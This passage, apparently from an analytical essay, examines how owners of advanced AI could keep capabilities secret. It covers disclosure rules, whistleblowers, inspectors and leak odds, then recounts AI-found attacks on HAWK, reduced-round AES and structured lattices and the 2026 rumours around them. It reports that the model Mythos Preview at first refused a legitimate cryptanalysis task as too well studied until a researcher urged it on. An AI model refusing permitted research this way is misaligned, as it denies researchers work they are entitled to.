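Delaney and Acharya want the US government to go further and require companies to disclose their most capable internal systems, how they use them and how they protect them. They also suggest that CAISI test models earlier, before a company prepares them for release. The AI Futures Project proposes much more public disclosure. Once a developer's models reach an agreed score, it would have the developer publish its best internal results and let at least ten thousand outside researchers use, under heavy monitoring, every model the developer itself uses. This would make it hard to hide how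 capable the models were, even if the developer kept the way they worked secret.

Disclosure rules work best on companies that obey the law and have something to lose. A government can exempt its own secret project from them. The AI Futures Project expects the leaders of an AGI project to bring in the White House so that an employee who took his worries there would look like a traitor, since the president would already know and approve.

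### Spies, whistleblowers and inspectors

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2025 catalogue of ways states could check on one another, rates secret internal systems as harder to monitor than public ones. *Verifying Restrictions*, another such catalogue from 2026, lists 28 methods for enforcing a ban on certain AI research. Eight are for covert projects, and nearly all of those eight depend on people.

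It gives whistleblowers the highest priority. It proposes secure, anonymous ways to report a secret project, with rewards like those of the American financial regulator, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Informants from other countries might also want asylum for their families.

Intelligence agencies could listen to the communications of suspected organisations and search financial records for chip rentals or unusual hiring. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI, so an agency could keep track of many of them. The catalogue also includes interviews with researchers, sting operations against people willing to join an illegal project, and lie detectors, although scientists have not established that lie detectors are reliable for screening staff.

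International inspectors could search buildings and computers. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which may not refuse. No member has ever used this right. An inspector inside an AI laboratory could learn some things that a satellite could not, because researchers usually keep records of their ideas and experiments.

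The catalogue suggests permanent auditors for organisations that admit to doing sensitive research. The United States has kept resident inspectors at every nuclear power station since 1978. METR's stay at Anthropic was similar, but short and voluntary. Unlike a nuclear operator, Anthropic could also decide which of its inspectors' findings to remove.

All of these methods assume an agreement that bans the research. No such agreement exists, and a company that uses its best model internally normally breaks no law. An employee who revealed the project could expect no reward and might be sued for breach of contract. Current practice is therefore weaker than this list of methods might suggest.

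The number of people who know also makes a large difference. Suppose each of them has an independent 0.5 per cent chance of revealing the secret in a given year. With 1,000 people, the chance that it lasts the year is less than 1 per cent:

$$0.995^{1000}\approx 0.007$$

If each of 50 people has a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking a secret in a given year, the chance that none of them does is 78 per cent. The AI Futures Project imagines a few dozen people in charge of checking whether the newest systems are safe. Bletchley Park and the organisations around it kept their secret with more than ten thousand people. At 0.5 per cent each, they would have produced about one leak a week, so wartime discipline must have made the individual risk far smaller. Modern AI researchers live under no such discipline, and many move between competing companies.

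Automation may solve that problem for the owner by replacing most of the people. *Verifying Restrictions* points out that AI systems are easy to copy and harder to find than human researchers, especially if they are small enough to run on ordinary computers. Few people would object if inspectors monitored these systems much more closely than they could decently monitor human researchers, but the inspectors would still have to know where the systems were.

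Rivals can also break in. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and took information about the design of its models. A rival may learn far more from a theft like this than from a satellite image, because the stolen information can include the algorithms as well as the size of the project. Everybody else may learn nothing, since neither the thief nor the victim has much reason to announce the theft.

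Outsiders can sometimes get access to a company's internal models without breaking in. Delaney and Acharya report that in July 2025 an employee of the Department of Government Efficiency, a US government office, accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal language models.

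## When the AI discovers a way to break codes

An AI model that finds a way to break a widely used cipher gives its owner the same kind of secret that Britain had in 1941. The owner can run the model on private computers, keep the method secret and decrypt messages already intercepted. This use of AI is as passive as Bletchley Park's codebreaking. In 2026, AI models began to find weaknesses in cryptography that human experts had missed, though none of the published weaknesses lets anyone read protected messages today.

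### A symmetry in HAWK

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) describes two attacks that the company's researchers found with Mythos Preview. The model had already found mistakes in how programmers wrote cryptographic software. The new attacks exploit the underlying mathematics, so they would work even against software with no such mistakes.

One of the attacks was against HAWK, a digital signature scheme. A digital signature shows that a message or file comes from the holder of a private key and that nobody has changed it since. HAWK's designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, which could break most of today's signature schemes if anyone built a large enough one. NIST was considering HAWK as a future standard, and experts had reviewed it in two rounds over two years.

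HAWK relies on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. A grid can have symmetries. For example, the pattern on squared paper looks the same after a 90-degree turn. Earlier researchers had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice could use it to attack the scheme. They had not established whether this was feasible, but Mythos Preview found such a symmetry.

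The attack halves the effective length of HAWK's keys. For the smallest version, the expected work of recovering a private key fell from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸:

$$\frac{2^{64}}{2^{38}} = 2^{26} \approx 67\text{ million}$$

Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, says the new attack takes a few hours on a single server. If it takes three hours, the old attack would have taken about 23,000 years. Attacks on the larger versions remain impractical. Doubling the key size could restore HAWK's strength, but would remove much of its appeal. According to Birch, HAWK's designers confirmed the finding and withdrew the scheme from NIST's process.

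The search took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The researcher in charge knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on matters such as how to keep track of ideas. Several copies of the model worked together, and one dismissed the key idea as infeasible before another found a way to make it work.

Someone who breaks a signature scheme can forge messages but cannot read other people's. This is an active attack, because the forger has to send the forgery to somebody, as Flame's makers did. It might be harder to recognise than Flame's certificate, because a forger who has recovered the private key can sign exactly as its owner would. The victim could discover the forgery by checking his own records, but would probably suspect that someone had stolen the key rather than broken the scheme.

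### Seven rounds of AES

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) is the most widely used cipher in which sender and receiver share one key. The version with 128-bit keys scrambles each block of data in ten rounds. Researchers often attack versions with fewer rounds to learn how large the full cipher's safety margin is. Mythos Preview improved the best attack of its type on seven rounds.

Attacks of this type store a huge table of intermediate results and look values up in it instead of recalculating them. At one stage, the previous best attack had to try 256 possible values and look up each one. Mythos Preview devised a kind of fingerprint, which it called a Möbius Bridge, that is the same for all 256 values, so the attacker no longer has to try each one. The fingerprint takes longer to calculate, but with some further shortcuts the whole attack is 200 to 800 times faster.

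The attack is still far from practical. The earlier work it builds on assumes that the attacker can get the target to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages. At a billion messages a second, that would take more than a million billion years. Because the attacker must choose the messages, the attack, like differential cryptanalysis, is not normally passive.

People did little of the work at first. Mythos Preview initially refused to work on the problem because it considered AES too well studied. A researcher told it that models tend to assume such problems are impossible and give up, and over the following days urged it to look for something worth publishing. It found the improved attack in about a week, for roughly $100,000. Two researchers then took nearly a month to convince themselves that the attack was correct.

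Other attacks are much easier to check. The model also found an attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices. This attack recovers the key in under an hour on a desktop computer, so anyone can test it by picking a random key and seeing whether the attack finds it. The difference matters for secrecy because an owner with only a theoretical result may need outside experts to check it, and any of them could talk. An owner whose attack could read real messages would not need those experts, because the readable text would show that the attack works.

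The discovery would be almost invisible from outside. Bletchley needed about 210 bombes, whereas each of the July attacks needed one or two researchers and too little computing to show up in a satellite image. These figures support Pruet and colleagues' suggestion that a small data centre could be enough. Anthropic has built a public test called CryptanalysisBench with academics at ETH Zurich, Tel Aviv University and TU Berlin. Outsiders can use it to measure how well a model attacks many ciphers, but only if they have access to the model.

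### The rumours of November

On October 22, Birch wrote that cryptography was conspicuously absent from a list of 376 mathematics papers that OpenAI had released. A company hiding a codebreak would leave such a gap, but so would one that had not worked on cryptography or had tried and failed.

On 16 November Anthropic privately sent several cryptographers new results about lattices. Rumours spread over the next two weeks. *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026), from the live tracker America 2.0, follows them from anonymous posts to a 25 November blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who trusted what he had heard but had not seen the work. Two days later he added that the one breakthrough he specifically knew about would not endanger any system in current use.

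Many people feared for RSA, a method that protects much of the internet's traffic. An RSA public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who can find the two primes can calculate the private key. That is easy for 143, which is 11 × 13, but nobody has publicly shown how to do it for the 617-digit numbers of RSA-2048. Where RSA protects the keys to the messages, a fast way to find the primes would be nearly ideal for passive decryption, because an eavesdropper could use it on recorded traffic on his own computers.

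*Nature* discussed the possibility on 26 November, and by the weekend the speculation was widespread. Cook (2026), in *Cryptography in the Age of AI*, saw reason to doubt that the companies were holding back such results. Steve Weis, an engineer at Anthropic, posted a link to the website of a new body, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which promised a statement. The group had 21 members from universities, research institutions and industry, according to *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026). Many people took the post as a hint, though Weis said that he had not meant it as one and that the group was independent of Anthropic.

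Elon Musk said he had heard from "a few people" that an AI company might have cracked RSA-2048. On Monday 30 November, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency announced that it was reviewing such claims. The headline of *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) presented this as a warning from the agency that RSA might have been cracked. A reader could easily have counted Musk, the agency and the headline as three pieces of evidence, though all three may have come from the same rumour.

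Charles Hoskinson, one of the cryptographers Anthropic had briefed, unintentionally gave away the title of the main paper. He had published a hash of the title so that he could later prove he had known it. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *Now It Can Be Told* that Michael DeBono used two AI models, Gemini and Fable, to guess plausible titles until one title produced the same hash. A hash conceals a text only if nobody can guess the text, and the codebreakers at Bletchley had also relied on guessable wording.

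### What the lattice papers contained

Later that day Anthropic released four papers, with proofs in Lean. An unreleased research version of Claude had found the results. The main paper describes a new way for a quantum computer to attack the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of NIST's standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. ML-DSA is for signatures. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, so breaking it could help an eavesdropper read messages.

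Both standards hide a secret in equations that are slightly wrong. Suppose the secret numbers are 3 and 5, and we keep only remainders after dividing by 17. Then 2 × 3 + 4 × 5 = 26, which leaves 9, and 3 + 3 × 5 = 18, which leaves 1. We publish 10 and 0 instead, so each answer is off by one. Someone who solves the published equations by school algebra gets 15 and 12 instead of 3 and 5. With two unknowns, an attacker could try every possible error, but the real systems have hundreds of unknowns. To keep keys short, the standards also use structured lattices, in which many of the multipliers repeat in a regular pattern that the new attack exploits.

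It changes how fast the work grows as the problem gets larger. Suppose, with invented figures, that the old attack takes 2ⁿ steps for a problem of size n and the new one takes

$$2^{20(\log_2 n)^2}$$

At n = 256, the old attack takes 2²⁵⁶ steps and the new one takes 2¹²⁸⁰, so the new one is far slower. At n = 4,096, the old attack takes 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ steps and the new one takes 2²⁸⁸⁰, so the new one is far faster, although neither is practical.

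CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), published the same day, judges that the real attack is in a similar position. The attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against even the smallest versions of the two standards, vastly more than the best known attacks need. Stronger versions of the standards also add more components of size 256 instead of making each component larger, and the new attack does best when components are large. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and some of its other results strengthen the case for unstructured lattices.

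Aaronson was more pessimistic than the review group. He thought cryptographers could no longer consider structured lattices safe from quantum computers and expected them to fall back on unstructured ones, which need longer keys. CIRG expected the attack to improve but recommended continuing the move to the current standards, because a much smaller quantum computer would be enough to break the older systems they replace. The two views differ mainly on how much to trust a system after one theoretical advance against it. Neither implies that anyone could read traffic protected by ML-KEM. Martin (2026), in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, adds that ML-KEM now protects about 70 per cent of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare, typically alongside an older method, so an eavesdropper would usually have to break both.

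### The warnings of December

On Tuesday the rumours seemed to be exaggerated accounts of the lattice papers. On Wednesday 2 December the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". They said the discoveries were not an immediate and widespread threat. The NSA separately told the operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and four other companies supported the call the same day, in OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*.

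The agencies did not name the companies or the affected systems. *Feds: AI firms disclosed 'recent discoveries' on cryptography* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) points to two signs that the warning might not be about the lattice papers. The NSA had written of "companies" in the plural, and its guidance left the lattice standards unchanged. *NSA urges immediate shift to safer, new encryption* (Sabin, 2026) also raises the possibility of further breakthroughs that nobody had made public.

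By 5 December, press reports cited in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Mowshowitz, 2026) had attributed the warning to unpublished findings at both OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies confirmed this later that day. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), they said that "in recent months" researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

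There are thus four sets of findings, and the public knows much less about the last than about the others:

| Finding | Made public | What an attacker could do with it | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK | 28 July | Forge signatures in the smallest version, which nobody used | Paper and working code |
| AES, 7 of 10 rounds | 28 July | Nothing practical | Paper |
| Structured lattices | 30 November | Nothing practical, even with a quantum computer | Papers and Lean proofs |
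| Weaknesses behind the NSA's warning | 2 and 5 December | Undisclosed | Withheld |

Some clues to the fourth set have come from people who know more. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, wrote that his company had been "briefed on something". Ma (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that Prince advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, another common basis for public-key cryptography, could be at risk. That advice may be a precaution, and it doesn't show that either method has a new weakness.

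The NSA's guidance gives a reason to doubt the most alarming possibility, that the agency knows a fast way to find the primes behind an RSA key. The agency suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet change. If the running time of a fast method grew with the cube of the key's length, moving from 2,048 to 3,072 bits would make an attack take only about 3.4 times as long. This would be strange advice from an agency that knew of such a method, but the NSA may simply be repeating older recommendations. The guidance also does not say that anyone has broken or weakened the methods it tells operators to remove.

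### What gave the secret away

The Information's *Why Anthropic's Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* traces the clues about these findings to vague posts by employees, researchers who said they had seen the results, and alarmed talk among cryptographers. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, for example, posted that he had seen a "very significant" result, though not one about RSA. Most of the people who gave clues knew something because Anthropic wanted experts to review the lattice papers before publishing them, and nobody discovered the findings by noticing that someone was reading their messages.

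In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, Knodel (2026) finds it ironic that a group formed to give measured advice added to the panic by announcing its existence. She thinks people mistook ordinary coordination over careful disclosure for evidence of a catastrophe. They were wrong about the lattice papers, but they had some reason to take notice, because eminent cryptographers are more likely to form a group and plan a statement when there is something to review.

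The lattice papers also helped hide the other findings, though there is no sign that Anthropic intended this. Once the papers were out, people had a harmless explanation for the rumours and less reason to look for another secret. On 3 December, a day after the agencies' warning, Knodel still wrote that "we are largely fine". Two days later, the companies confirmed that they had found separate weaknesses.

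In the end the owners themselves revealed the second secret to the government, which told everybody to change their encryption. This was close to what the cryptographer Yu Yu had recommended in *Nature*. He proposed announcing that an attack exists, withholding the details and giving people time to switch.

CIRG would like AI companies to go further and report which systems they tried to break, which resisted and how much effort they spent on each. These reports would help people choose safe systems. If a company that regularly reported its failed attempts then left out an important cipher, people would also have reason to suspect it had broken that cipher.

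### An owner who only wanted to read

An intelligence agency that had found the same weaknesses and wanted to use them to read messages would have had no reason to publish a paper, brief Cloudflare or assemble a panel. If the attack worked in practice, the agency could have tested it on recorded traffic. Nearly everything that alerted the public in November and December came from reviewing the findings or repairing the damage, and the agency would have done neither.

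The agency would, however, have had to think about its own side's messages. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses separately, and they point out that "American labs are not the only research labs". If three other groups each have an independent 20 per cent chance of finding a given weakness within a year, there is about a 49 per cent chance that at least one of them will (1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49). An agency that keeps quiet therefore leaves its own country's banks and companies exposed to anyone else who finds the weakness. If it tells those banks and companies to change their encryption, it may alert the people whose messages it is reading.

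In 2026 a government could have urged a switch to post-quantum cryptography without mentioning AI. President Trump had ordered federal agencies in June to finish moving to post-quantum cryptography by 2035, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for their most important systems. Google had already recommended 2029. A government that brought its deadlines forward by a few years and blamed quantum computers would have surprised few people. The American agencies gave up this cover story when they mentioned the AI companies' discoveries. Schneier (2026) wrote in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that the NSA's call had surprised him because the post-quantum methods are relatively new.

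One reply is that the agency would probably not be the first to know. The strongest models belong to commercial companies, whose staff post on social media and consult academics, so a rival might hear of a codebreak before any agency could exploit it. The events of November give this reply some support, but they also suggest that companies leak news of a discovery more readily than its details. Most of the reliable leaks concerned the lattice results, which Anthropic had shown to outsiders and was about to publish. Aaronson, who had heard a great deal, wrote on 30 November that he had no specific information about any imminent danger to current encryption, only rumours he could neither trace nor dismiss. On 5 December the public still did not know which systems the two companies had found weaknesses in.

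A vague rumour can be enough to make a company protect its own messages, because it can move to post-quantum cryptography without knowing what is wrong with the old methods. But the move is slow: Anthropic and OpenAI are hurrying and still expect to need until the first half of 2027, and many others will take years. Changing the cipher also doesn't protect messages that somebody has already recorded. The German navy could shut Hut 8 out of the U-boats' traffic on a single day, whereas an AI-discovered weakness in common encryption could remain useful long after everyone had heard of it. In the terms used earlier, its L may be low for the first few years and close to 1 in the end, so its owner would lose less from early exposure than the Allies would have lost with Ultra.

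A general model could also help its owner process decrypted messages. Bletchley needed so many people partly because somebody had to translate the decrypts, sort them and decide which ones mattered. A model running on the owner's computers could do much of that work. The owner could then read far more messages while letting fewer people into the secret, which would remove one of the few traces Bletchley left, its large staff.
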